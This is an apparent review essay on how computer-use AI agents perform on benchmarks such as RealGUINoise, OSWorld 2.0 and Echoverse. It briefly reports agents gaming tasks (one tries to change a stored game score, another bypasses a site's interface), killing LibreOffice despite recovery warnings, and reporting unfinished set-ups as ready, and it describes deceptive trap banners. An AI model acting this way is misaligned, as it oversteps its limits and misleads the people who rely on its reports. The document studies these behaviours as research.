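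RealGUINoise has 172 web tasks, 35 phone tasks and 42 kinds of disturbance. Five web agents and two phone agents got three attempts at each task, each up to ten steps long. An agent passed a task if any attempt succeeded. Claude Computer Use ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the other six agents ran on GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also judged the recordings, and in a pilot its judgments of task success matched those of human reviewers 94% of the time.

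Every agent did worse with the disturbances. Self-Operating Computer, the best web agent, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and WebVoyager's agent fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. The web agents lost between 13.8% and 42.9% of their undisturbed scores. Both phone agents solved 14 of 35 tasks (40%) undisturbed, but with disturbances Mobile-Agent-E solved 9 (25.7%) and AppAgent only 3 (8.6%).

Best-of-three scores can understate the loss. If an agent's chance of success on each attempt falls from 50% to 40%, it loses a fifth of its successes, but its best-of-three score falls only from 87.5% to 78.4%, about a tenth.

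The next table shows the average loss by type, again as a share of the undisturbed score.

| Type | What changes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | When things appear, for example through delays or an incoming call | 35.3% |
| Logical | What the page seems to mean, through misleading or contradictory content | 26.7% |
| Behavioural | How controls respond | 23.1% |
| Visual | How the page looks | 16.0% |

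Losses from individual disturbances ranged from almost nothing, for a blurred grey page, to 100%, for an incoming phone call. Each kind of disturbance had only about five tasks, so these extremes are not precise. The phone call also appears only in the phone tasks, where the agents were more fragile to begin with, and this may have raised the temporal figure. Still, interruptions seem to matter more than appearance. The pattern is similar in AgentHijack, where stars and subtitles did much less harm than pop-ups and a locked screen.

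Some of the disturbances are traps. In one shopping task, the agent had to search for a white dress and report its name. It clicked a deceptive banner and landed on a page that read "You are hijacked!", then searched the page's source code for the dress. By the time it returned to the search box, it had run out of steps. People completed a sample of the disturbed tasks within ten steps, so the limit is feasible, but it leaves little time to recover from a mistake. Wu and colleagues also measured how often agents avoided unsafe actions such as clicking the banner. Claude Computer Use's rate fell from 98.6% to 78.6%.

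Even when an agent succeeded both with and without a disturbance, its two recordings differed. The number of steps that had to be added, removed or replaced to turn one into the other averaged 81% of the undisturbed recording's length. Agents vary a lot from run to run even without a disturbance, so the disturbance can't account for all of this difference.

### Why the comparison of agent designs is exploratory

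Wu and colleagues compared agents that click a position on the screen with agents that first pick an element, such as a numbered button. The table shows the agents' losses from visual disturbances alone.

| Agent | Platform | Chooses its target by | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Web | Tool call | 6.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | Web | Screen position | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Web | Screen position | 10.1% |
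| Mobile-Agent-E | Phone | Screen position | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Web | Element | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Web | Element | 41.4% |
| AppAgent | Phone | Element | 62.5% |

Agents that click on positions lost less than agents that pick elements. But the seven agents also differ in what they see, how they plan and whether they check their work, and one runs on a different model. Seven agents are too few to separate these influences, so Wu and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. The phone figures probably rest on about twenty tasks, so Mobile-Agent-E's 12.5% could come from a single task.

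The pattern fits Sager and colleagues' suspicion that text-based agents are more brittle, but TimeWarp's results do not. Testing the same agent with each way of clicking, and changing nothing else, would be much more informative than either result.

### One app, ten users

Personal content makes a lasting difference to the screen. A music app shows one user jazz and another heavy metal, even though the buttons are in the same places. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) filled ten simulated phone apps, including versions of Spotify, Reddit and WeChat, with content suited to ten invented users, without changing the layout. They tested six open models on 1,200 tasks, 120 for each user.

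Half the tasks had a target that appeared in every user's app, such as a particular post, and the other half had a target from the user's own content. The instruction either named the target or described it indirectly, for example as "a gardening post seeking flower ideas".

The models succeeded on 50.0% of the tasks on average, from 43.8% for the worst-served user to 53.1% for the best-served. The gap was 6.9 points for shared targets and 13.6 points for personal ones.

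Chance could account for much of this spread, as it could for the text-based agents in TimeWarp. With 720 attempts per user and a 50% chance of success on each, the best and worst of ten scores would typically be about six points apart even on identical phones. For shared targets, with 360 attempts per user, the expected gap is about eight points, more than the 6.9 observed. These estimates overstate the role of chance because some tasks are nearly always easy or hard, but the gap for shared targets is still weak evidence that an agent serves some users better than others. The gap for personal targets is larger, but those tasks differ between users.

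The models solved between 16.7% and 25.8% of the tasks for all ten users. These rates also need a baseline, because succeeding ten times in a row is hard even on an unchanged screen, as GPT-5's results on OSWorld show.

Models often opened a similar item in the user's list instead of scrolling to the right one, and sometimes chose the wrong item when the right one was already visible. The success rate for steps on screens with personal content was about 12 points lower than on screens that were the same for everyone, though this may simply be because choosing from a long list is harder than pressing a menu button. Park and colleagues found a smaller difference, of 4.9 points, in recordings of 83 real users. In one recording, a user wanted to check a delivery and the model chose the shop's name instead of "Track package".

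Their remedy, RePAIR, is a form of reinforcement learning that scores attempts for two users together, in groups containing two attempts from each user's phone. The model gets credit for completing the steps that involve personal content. Ordinary trajectory fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on new users from 47.5% to 55.1%, and RePAIR raised it further to 64.5%. The share of tasks solved for all ten users fell from 22.5% to 20.0% after fine-tuning, then rose to 27.5% with RePAIR.

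Variety seems to have helped here, as it did in TimeWarp. After ten rounds of training, a model trained on eight users scored 9.7 points higher than one trained on a single user. The new users had the same apps and kinds of task as the training users, so the result doesn't show that the skill carries over to other apps.

### Whether stronger models cope better

In AgentHijack, the three UI-TARS models lost between 21% and 27% of their undisturbed scores on average, while the weaker general-purpose models lost between 31% and 65%. This is weak evidence that better agents are more robust, because UI-TARS-72B lost a larger share than the 7B version of the same generation, and the general-purpose models' undisturbed scores were so low that a handful of tasks changes their percentages considerably. All nine models scored far below the 86% that Claude Fable 5 reached on OSWorld, although with many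 more steps.

The disturbances in RealGUINoise also affected the newest models in these tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Of the four web agents that used GPT-5.5, OpenManus lost 13.8% of its score and WebVoyager lost 42.9%. A better model therefore doesn't guarantee a robust agent, and the software around the model can make a large difference. In the wallpaper experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest scores but also the clearest loss, while Kimi K2.5 was already so inconsistent on the standard desktop that a new wallpaper could hardly make it worse.

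## From familiar applications to unfamiliar ones: OSWorld 2.0 and other transfer tests

AgentHijack and RealGUINoise disturbed software that agents could already use to some extent. Employers will also want agents to work in largely unfamiliar programs and to complete jobs that span several programs. High scores on OSWorld are poor evidence that agents can do either, because most of its tasks stay within one program and developers have had more than two years to practise on the same few programs.

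### The same models on OSWorld and OpenComputer

OpenComputer, one of the two tests that Deskif-Bench took tasks from, covers 33 desktop applications. Seven models have scores on both OpenComputer and the repaired OSWorld. The figures below come from two pages on Wizwand, a site that collects test results: *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)* and *Computer Use on OpenComputer*.

| Model | OSWorld | OpenComputer | Share of OSWorld score kept |
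|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 64.4% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% | 80% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 56.2% | 32.3% | 57% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% | 24% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 41.8% | 7.8% | 19% |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% | 11% |

OpenComputer's tasks may be harder, which would lower every model's score, but that alone doesn't easily explain the results of GUI-OWL, a small model built for operating screens. GUI-OWL scored four points below Qwen-3.5-27B on OSWorld and almost 27 points below it on OpenComputer. It also beat the general-purpose Qwen-3.5-9B by ten points on OSWorld but scored slightly below it on OpenComputer. Perhaps GUI-OWL learned OSWorld's programs better than it learned computer use in general.

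Size seems to matter at least as much as specialised training, because Qwen-3.5-9B also lost four fifths of its score. GUI-OWL still often completed part of a task, with an average partial score of 27.8%, but it took an average of 74 steps per task, compared with 19 for GPT-5.4.

An agent may also face an unfamiliar operating system. *Agent S2* (2025) describes an agent system that led OSWorld, which runs on Ubuntu, in spring 2025. The system also beat the previous best agent on WindowsAgentArena by a relative 52.8%. *Surfer 2* describes the tasks there as very similar to OSWorld's, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer. The result shows that a lead on one system can carry over to another, but not that training on one improves an agent on the other. To test that, researchers would have to train copies of one model on Ubuntu, on Windows and on both, with the same number of recordings each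 time, and test every copy on both systems.

### OSWorld 2.0: a morning's work instead of two minutes

In June 2026 XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the first OSWorld. Tasks involve an average of 2.44 applications or web services, up from 1.35, and the software now includes the video editor Shotcut, the audio program REAPER and the reference manager Zotero.

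Having learned from its repairs, the team built its own copies of 31 websites, including an email inbox, a bank and a team chat, so that no outside company can change their layout or block the agent. Two people carried out each task from start to finish, and the team then had several agents attempt it to expose loopholes and overly strict checks.

A task has 27 checkpoints on average, and the checker applies them to the final state of the machine. Most are ordinary programs. Language models judge the rest, such as whether an email suits its context, and these checkpoints account for 11.53% of the total score. An agent completes a task in full only if it passes every checkpoint, but the partial score gives credit for the ones it passes.

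*OSWorld 2.0* reports ten tasks in which an email or chat message can arrive while the agent is working, with information that alters the job, and six in which something on the screen keeps moving. Six tasks require the agent to ask the user a question, and a language model with a fixed set of facts plays the user. A large majority of the tasks have none of these additions.

### One expense claim

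In task 008 the user asks for help with submitting a reimbursement claim in a system called ExpenseFlow. The agent has to work out the rest:

1. It reads a guideline to find the account codes and the rules for attachments.
2. It collects receipts and e-tickets from the user's email and compares them with charges in a bank account. An Airbnb receipt shows several dollar amounts, and only one is right for the claim.
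3. It opens an earlier claim to find the user's personal ID, which the instruction doesn't give.
4. It notices an email that arrives partway through and changes one of the figures, and corrects what it has already entered.
5. It spots an inconsistency in the evidence and asks the user about it.
6. It attaches the documents, reviews the claim and submits it.

In a September 2026 talk on *OSWorld 2.0*, Mengqi Yuan, who co-wrote the test, said the team weights checkpoints by importance and difficulty. Entering a name correctly might earn few points, while getting the fact the claim depends on right might earn many more. The order in which an agent reaches the checkpoints doesn't matter, because the checker has no access to the intermediate steps. An agent that goes wrong early on can still earn the later points.

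If an agent misses only the email, and the affected checkpoint carries a tenth of the weight, its partial score is 90%, but the claim is for the wrong amount. If somebody checks the claim before it goes to the employer, the agent has still saved that person a lot of work. If nobody does, the employer receives an incorrect claim despite the high score.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed in roughly this way. It retained much of the evidence across the long series of screens, but it had lost exact details of the daily allowances and attachments by the time it submitted.

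### Scores from June to December 2026

In July, Clark (2026) predicted in *Import AI 464* that scores on the new test would climb as they had on the old one. Scores have since risen, although the test has changed over the same period. The table combines results from XLANG Lab's paper, the data company Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, the tracking site Steel.dev, and a comparison of recent models in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

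| Model | Test and who ran it | Partial score | Completed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | June release, XLANG Lab | 49.5% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June release, XLANG Lab | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI's leaderboard, best entry | 77.7% | 44.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August release with modified tasks and grading, Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% |
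| GPT-6 Astra | August release, offline tasks, OpenAI | 72.6% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | August release, offline tasks, best of three runs, Google | 69.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | 79.5% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | 81.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | OSWorld 2.1, offline tasks | 89.3% | – |

The newest results use a revised test, OSWorld 2.1. GPT-6 Astra scores seven points higher on it than on the August release, and Claude Fable 5.1 scores almost six points higher, at 83.5%. These models presumably didn't improve in the meantime, so six or seven points of Fable 5.2's 89.3% may also come from the revision or from different settings. Fable 5.2 is 5.8 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.1.

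Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 twice with the same effort setting and tools, once with 44.33% of tasks completed in full and once with 31.43%. The gap is about 14 tasks, and the most likely reason is that the two results come from different releases of the test. Sources also differ on Fable 5.1, which Yuan put above 45%. Anthropic's models have scored zero on some tasks because their safeguards intervened, so the scores can understate what the models can do.

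We can't tell from Fable 5.2's partial score how many tasks it finished, because agents with very different partial scores can complete similar numbers of tasks. Sai, an agent from Simular, completed 28.25% of the tasks with a partial score of 73.0%, while a smaller agent discussed below completed 25.9% with a partial score of only 48.1%. Among trackers, Epoch AI charts only completed tasks, whereas Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score because it separates them better.

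GPT-6.2 Astra is in neither Anthropic's comparison nor Snorkel AI's ranking for OSWorld 2.0, but it leads Snorkel AI's ranking for Agents' Last Exam with 47.5%, against 46.9% for Fable 5.2. Qian describes that test as having more than a thousand tasks from 55 professional fields. Only about a third of its public tasks list graphical software as the main tool, so it is weaker evidence of how well a model operates unfamiliar screens.

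### What agents get wrong over hundreds of steps

XLANG Lab examined failed attempts by its June models and found that agents dropped constraints, overlooked new information, guessed when they should have asked, and submitted work without checking it. Clicking and coding were seldom the problem. Misplaced clicks were also rare in the audit of older tests.

Two models made different mistakes on task 035, which involves purchase orders. While the agent is reading one request, a chat message overrides an earlier rule, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted vendors. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook file's code directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed one person's approval for a Salesforce purchase.

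Low scores on tasks with mid-task messages don't prove that the messages caused the failures, since the same tasks are often difficult in other ways. The team therefore read three models' attempts and checked whether the agent had handled each difficulty, failed because of it, or never reached it. From these readings and the scores, the team concluded that agents were weakest at recovering facts nobody had stated, tracking many items, resolving contradictions and keeping up with changes.

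Each model also used less than 7% of its action budget on recovering from and repairing its own mistakes. Yuan traces many errors to memory. For example, an agent reads a number near the start and has lost it by step 300.

Timing causes a different kind of failure. On a hotel booking site, a pop-up moves around while the model is deciding what to do. The model correctly finds the close button in its screenshot but misclicks because the button has moved by the time the click arrives.

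This diagnosis describes models that completed at most a fifth of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 completes more than twice as many, and it may have improved on some of these weaknesses more than others.

### Why office software is hard to cover

Giving agents practice in more programs, the obvious remedy for unfamiliar software, is difficult when the software is professional. XLANG Lab found that companies rarely share complete workflows, which contain sensitive data and depend on in-house tools. Public tutorials mostly cover introductions and isolated problems. An environment also needs accounts with a plausible history, so the team had to invent users whose emails, bank charges and earlier claims were consistent.

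Conventions differ between programs as well. A spreadsheet has cells, a video editor has a timeline and FreeCAD has a tree of dependent shapes, and knowing one program's conventions helps little with another's. In task 103, the agents read the dimensions from an engineering drawing and built a support bracket that looked right but had the wrong geometry.

A screen shows only part of a program's state. In Yuan's example, a user asks for two adjacent concert seats. Two seats look adjacent on the seating chart, but their numbers in the page code aren't adjacent. The agent has to decide which source to trust, and it won't notice the conflict if it looks at only one.

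There is also no common programming interface that would let an agent avoid the screen. Blender and GRASS GIS each have their own, and many business portals offer none to ordinary users. Agent developers have therefore had to write helpers for each program by hand. Yuan's team has not yet covered specialist software for medicine, law or finance, and she considers it an open question whether those fields need different abilities or only more of the same ones.

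### Agent S4: an agent that writes its own interfaces

Agashe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Agent Interfaces*, tried to automate that work. Their system, Agent S4, builds a collection of small programs, such as one that edits a whole range of spreadsheet cells at once, together with notes on when to use them. ANIS, the system tested alongside Deskif-Bench, starts from a list of what a program can do. Agent S4 starts from recordings of what went wrong:

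1. A task agent attempts 30 invented practice tasks with a starter collection.
2. A second agent, which runs on the same model, reads the recordings and scores. It then revises the collection or merges two versions of it.
3. The task agent tries the new version on the practice tasks and on 16 validation tasks from OSWorld 2.0, which the second agent never sees.
4. To choose the next version to develop, the system draws two at random and takes the one with the higher validation score.

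After 25 rounds, the researchers chose the version that had completed the most validation tasks. Both agents used Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model whose weights never changed, but two stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, planned and wrote the practice tasks.

A video task shows how the collection helps. The agent had to crop a watermark out of a clip in Shotcut and export a file smaller than 1 MiB. With the starter collection, it clicked through Shotcut's window, repeatedly typed the crop values, and was still in the export settings after 300 steps and 87 minutes. With an evolved collection, it wrote the edit as a Shotcut project file and ran the program's own rendering engine. It exported a file within the limit in less than half as many steps.

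The model completed 25.9% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 with the final collection and 5.6% with a conventional fixed interface. Dividing the average cost by the success rate gives about $5 per completed task, compared with about $350 for Claude Opus 4.8, but the $5 excludes the cost of building the collection.

The evolution accounts for less than half of the 4.7-fold gain. The fixed-interface agent worked through the screen and completed 6 of the 108 tasks. The table shows the same model's results when it could run code directly, on the 92 tasks not used to choose a version.

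| Set-up | Tasks completed, of 92 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, no collection | 15 | 16.3% |
| Code and starter collection | 17 | 18.5% |
| Code and evolved collection | 22 | 23.9% |

The switch to running code therefore led to at least nine more tasks being solved, and 25 rounds of evolution led to five more. The 5.4-point gain from evolution could be chance, because the standard error of a difference between two such scores is at most six points by the coin-toss calculation used for the pop-up tests. The same collection helped GPT-5.6 Luna solve only two more tasks.

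Agashe and colleagues repeated the experiment on ScienceBoard, which has 169 tasks in six scientific programs, including ChimeraX for viewing molecules, KAlgebra for plotting and Lean for proofs. The model completed 41.4% of the tasks with the fixed interface, 55.0% with code and the starter collection, and 58.6% after evolution. The gain from evolution is again small, at six tasks, but it is in the same direction as in the other two comparisons. Together, the three results make a real benefit more likely than any one of them would alone.

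Neither experiment strictly tests unfamiliar programs. The practice tasks were new, but those for ScienceBoard used the same six programs as the test, and the OSWorld collection gained functions for Shotcut, REAPER and other programs in the test. Agent S4 is better evidence that brief practice can prepare an agent for a new program. If an update broke the generated functions, a developer could run the process again, as with ANIS.

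### Is the gap one of interface or of length?

Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in the first OSWorld and 20.6% of those in OSWorld 2.0. The two tests differ in their programs, the length of their tasks, the number of applications and how much the instructions leave out, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Results from the first OSWorld are of little use in separating their effects, because only about 12% of its tasks need more than 20 steps, by Epoch AI's count.

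The length of tasks could greatly lower completion rates even if agents had no weakness in particular programs. If a task has 27 checkpoints and an agent passes each with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p²⁷. An agent that is right 94% of the time would then finish only 19% of its tasks, and one that is right 97% of the time would finish 44%. Real checkpoints are far from independent. If they were independent, an agent with a partial score of 54.8% would complete almost none of its tasks, rather than 20.6%. But the calculation still shows why small errors matter much more in long tasks.

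The June results fit this to some extent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20–24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. Neither reached 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and neither completed any that took longer. GPT-5.5 finished 13% of tasks whether it was allowed 150, 300 or 500 steps, so the step limit alone doesn't explain its failures.

Yet even on the shortest group of tasks, the agents' success rate was far below that on the first OSWorld. Among the tasks that take a person less than half an hour, only 11.1% were also easy for the agents and 44.4% were hard, usually because they involved movement on the screen or checking an image, a video or a sound. A longer memory wouldn't remove these difficulties of perception and interaction.

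Agashe and colleagues' results separate the two causes better, though they did not set out to do so. With the same fixed interface, their model completed 41.4% of ScienceBoard's compact tasks in specialist programs, but only 5.6% of OSWorld 2.0's long tasks, many of which use common programs. Unfamiliar software was evidently less of an obstacle than long, complicated work. A different interface raised the score on the same long tasks from 5.6% to 25.9%. The agent software also changed, including the way it condenses a long history, so the interface may not account for the whole gain. Both causes still look large, and about three quarters of the long tasks remained unfinished even with the better interface.

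Researchers could test this more directly by cutting the OSWorld 2.0 tasks into short pieces and starting the agent on each one with all the earlier work done correctly. If the agent completes every piece but fails the whole task, its difficulty is with the task's length. If it keeps failing the pieces set in Shotcut or FreeCAD, its difficulty is with those applications.

### Two readings of the same scores

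Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026) bases its case partly on the scores at the time, 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam. It also argues that agents avoid the interfaces they are supposed to use. To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 searched the website's code for the address that receives bookings and sent one there directly. In a game-playing task, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to change the stored score. The company thinks models do this because they can't click and react as people do, and it calls larger models and more tokens a dead end.

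Scores have since moved against that prediction, with Claude Opus 5 more than doubling the July completion rate within months. Steelman Labs also exaggerates when it claims that agents bypassed the visible interface in most tasks, since XLANG Lab found that they did so in about a third. Agent S4's results suggest that code is often the more efficient route for today's models, though this may not be true for people. Steelman Labs is developing a separate model for mouse and keyboard control, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

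Part of the argument still holds, because some work can only be done through the screen and bypassing it can do harm. XLANG Lab describes an agent that tried to get past an unexpected prompt by repeatedly killing LibreOffice and ignoring the warnings about document recovery, when a careful assistant would have stopped to ask.

The optimism comes mainly from the companies that sell the models. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September that the model could handle spreadsheets, forms and web pages "often at superhuman speed" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI estimates that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A skilled person's median is about 96 minutes, so the speed claim is plausible. However, the 40-minute figure comes from a simulation of response times, and Astra's corresponding partial score is 72.6%.

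Scores on office work that spans several applications have also risen quickly. Fame Systems' *IT Trends & Tips for Users* describes AutomationBench as a simulation of such work. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4% on it, up from its predecessor's 17.1%. Fable 5.2 has since reached 51.4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 53.9%.

The best models have nearly solved short tasks in well-known programs. For long tasks, the two sides mostly cite different measures. Partial scores are approaching 90%, while the best completion rate on Snorkel AI's leaderboard is 44.33%. Someone who wants to hand over an expense claim without checking it needs to know the completion rate, but Anthropic's comparison of the newest models gives only partial scores.

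## Copies of real applications as training grounds, and agents that keep learning

An agent that will file expense claims must practise filing them, but few companies would let a half-trained model practise in their real accounts. AI laboratories therefore train agents on copies of business software and popular websites, and buy many of these copies from specialist firms. A copy does not change during training, but it can become outdated when the real application is updated. The alternative is to let the agent keep learning in the updated version.

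### Why the originals won't do

Live websites are poor training grounds because they block automated visitors and can't be reset between attempts. Much of the work companies want to automate also happens behind a login, in email, team chat, banking or customer records. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study of training environments, adds that the result of an attempt is hard to check from outside. The site owner's database would show whether a booking went through, but outsiders can't read it, so a second model has to judge from screenshots.

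Some owners deliberately keep agents out of their software. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how Amazon blocks ChatGPT's agent. Google has also tightened its limits on automated reading of products such as Gmail, which makes those products harder to copy. Other owners cooperate with AI developers. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, mention OpenAI's shopping partnerships with Shopify and Stripe. A partnership could be the easiest way to keep a copy current, because the owner knows what its next release will change.

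### What copies cost, and who updates them

Companies that build training environments hire overseas developers to copy sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats. A copied website often costs about $20,000, according to Kourabi and Patel, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT's agent. Three hundred copies at that price would cost $6 million, a small fraction of the more than $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending in a year on training environments of all kinds, including those for programming.

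Better copies cost much more. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. Tasks usually cost another $200 to $2,000 each, and one copy can support hundreds. At those prices, 300 tasks would cost between $60,000 and $600,000, several times the price of a simple website. A redesign that breaks the old tasks and checkers could therefore be expensive.

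The interviewees worried most about models that cheat the checker and about keeping quality up as production grows. A researcher at one laboratory complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that developers let a model write the site with little checking. Buyers also want some evidence that a task is possible, and several interviewees asked for a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, because a task that no attempt completes may be broken.

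Kourabi and Patel report that laboratories buy a copy once, reuse it for later models, and feed recordings from earlier runs back into training. Reuse lowers the cost per model, but a model may then learn from a version of a site that is several years old. No source here measures how fast these copies go out of date. The closest figures are the expiry rates for Mind2Web's tasks, but some of those tasks expired because the dates in them had passed, which is little evidence of a design's age.

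Laboratories revise their training material between models. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes how the developers of Alibaba's agent look for tasks and subjects the current model handles badly, then refresh the recordings and tasks before they train the next one. But they make these revisions in response to the model's weaknesses, not to changes in the software. If an agent did perfectly on an outdated copy of an application, its results would not show that the copy needed replacing.

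### How Echoverse builds an application

Echoverse has twelve artificial environments. Ten imitate types of application, including email, banking, health records and a holiday-let marketplace called EchoStay. The other two each contain many versions of a single control, a date picker in one and a set of search filters in the other.

AI agents do most of the building, under human supervision:

1. People write a few example scenarios and tasks. The system expands them into a specification and a list of claims that a program can check, such as that a booking page lets the user set the number of guests.
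2. Coding agents write the application and its database. Other agents test every claim, and a third group repairs what fails. The application moves on once at least 95% of the claims hold and no serious fault remains.
3. Agents write tasks about things that exist in the database. To confirm that each task is possible, an agent operates the interface and also reads the application's code.
4. When a task fails these tests, agents decide whether to repair the database, the interface, the instruction or the checker.
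5. GPT-5.4 attempts the finished tasks, and the checker keeps its successes as training recordings.

The checker compares the database before and after an attempt. If the task was to book a room, the database must contain the new booking afterward. A language model makes the final comparison, so that "$288" can match a stored price of $287.62, but its input doesn't include the screenshots or the agent's account of its work. Like the one in Δτ-Bench, the checker doesn't fail an attempt for making changes beyond the required ones.

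Because the checker doesn't depend on page layout, a developer could redesign EchoStay's screens without changing the expected answers. Adding a feature would take more work, because the developer would also have to add it to the database and the tasks.

### Depth, targeting and repair

Pandya and colleagues attribute the gains from training to the depth of an environment, its focus on something the agent does badly, and repeated repair. The evidence for these three properties differs a good deal.

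They call an environment deep if an agent can carry out every intended job from start to finish and early choices affect what happens later. To test the effect of depth, they built a shallow and a deep environment for each of two live websites, Allrecipes and Hugging Face. They trained one copy of a small model on the shallow pair and another on the deep pair, then tested both on the real sites using WebVoyager's tasks.

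| Website | Before training | After shallow training | After deep training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allrecipes | 80.0% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Hugging Face | 48.0% | 48.0% | 65.0% |

The researchers take this as evidence that a shallow environment can be worse than no training. But each site has only a few dozen tasks, so the five-point fall on Allrecipes is probably about two tasks, and the 17-point gain on Hugging Face is roughly six tasks out of 37. By the coin-toss calculation used for the pop-up tests, the Hugging Face gain has a standard error of about 11 points, so even that result is only suggestive. The two sets of recordings were also similar in size but not matched, although Microsoft's *Echoverse*, a shorter account of the project, describes the exposure as equal.

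A larger test of targeting uses the date-picker environment, which trains the agent on six kinds of date control in 100 designs and tests it on ten other kinds, including scroll wheels and calendars that look like heat maps. This resembles what happens when a redesign replaces one control with another. Training on date pickers raised the score on the unfamiliar kinds from 34.0% to 54.0%, but training on search filters alone raised it to 50.7%. Training on date pickers also raised the score on unfamiliar filters from 62.8% to 82.1%, close to the 84.1% reached by training on filters.

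Most of the gain on unfamiliar controls therefore came from something both kinds of practice teach, which may be as simple as checking that a click had an effect. The type of practice mattered more on familiar date pickers, where the score was 82.6% after practice with dates and 73.1% after practice with filters.

The environments were repaired only between rounds of training, so each task stayed the same throughout a round. In EchoStay, a faulty control for the number of guests stopped correct bookings from registering. Repairing it raised the share of affected bookings that an agent could complete from 48% to 78%. In EchoChat, the checker no longer matched the data, and only 34% of the tasks could be graded until agents repaired it. Both faults arose without any change in the real applications, so a copy needs maintenance of its own.

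After two rounds of this, the model trained on EchoStay scored 38.5%, up from 16.2%. Each score was measured on the tasks in the version of EchoStay the model had trained in. The rise therefore reflects both a better agent and a better test, and nobody can tell how much each contributed.

Repairing a copy can also make it too easy. Pandya and colleagues note that a person may have no trouble with a control that an agent can't operate, and they treat this as a defect in the environment. If the real website has a control that is just as hard for agents, the repaired copy no longer prepares them for it.

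### From the copies to live websites

Training on all twelve environments raised the average score of a nine-billion-parameter model from 36.5% to 67.1%. GPT-5.4, its teacher, scored 80.7%. Those tests used the Echoverse environments, including the controls kept out of training. The next table shows the same model's results on live websites, which were not used in its training. The hosted browser is a commercial service that avoids many of the blocks websites place on automated visitors.

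| Test | Browser | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Hosted | 66.5% | 71.5% |
| WebVoyager | Ordinary | 50.9% | 55.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Hosted | 40.5% | 43.4% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Ordinary | 29.5% | 37.2% |

The model gained about 31 points in the artificial environments but only three to eight on live sites. The smallest gain, 2.9 points, amounts to about nine of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks and could be due to chance. But all four differences are positive, and the WebVoyager gains are large enough to be fairly convincing if the researchers ran its full set of tasks. The hosted browser alone added more than 15 points to the untrained model's WebVoyager score, three times as much as the training did.

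The live tests mostly ask agents to find information on public sites, while Echoverse mainly trains them to change things in applications that require a login. Some of the gap must come from this difference in tasks, so it doesn't measure how unrealistic the copies are. To see whether a closer match helps, the team added EchoForge, which resembles GitHub, to an earlier, smaller mix of environments. The score on WebVoyager's GitHub tasks rose from 58.5% to 63.4%. Those percentages fit 24 and 26 successes out of 41, a difference of two tasks.

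More recordings from the same environments eventually stopped helping on live sites. As the number of recordings grew from 6,400 to 20,000, the WebVoyager score rose only from 54.8% to 55.6% and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%, while the average score inside Echoverse kept rising. Adding environments continued to raise the WebVoyager score. In TimeWarp, training on more designs also meant training on more recordings, so it was unclear which had helped. Since more recordings alone did little for live sites in Echoverse, variety is more likely to have helped.

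The researchers then trained the model further by reinforcement learning in five of the environments, and its score on 125 new tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.0%. The new tasks came from the same five environments, so the gain shows that the copies work for reinforcement learning but not that the extra skill carries over to other environments.

### Turning existing programs into environments

Many teams now automate this work. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) lists six systems that produce environments in bulk. A laboratory doesn't need to imitate a program it can run on its own machines, and three of the better documented systems work with real programs.

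In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) built environments for 200 programs, with 12,103 tasks. Each environment has a settings file and three scripts, which install the program, add realistic data, and prepare the starting state of one task. One agent writes the scripts and another inspects the result, because the first often used made-up data or left the program on its set-up screen, then reported that everything was ready. A vision model uses a checklist to mark attempts at the tasks. It also receives facts from the set-up scripts that the agent being tested doesn't see, such as the true position of a tumour in a medical scan.

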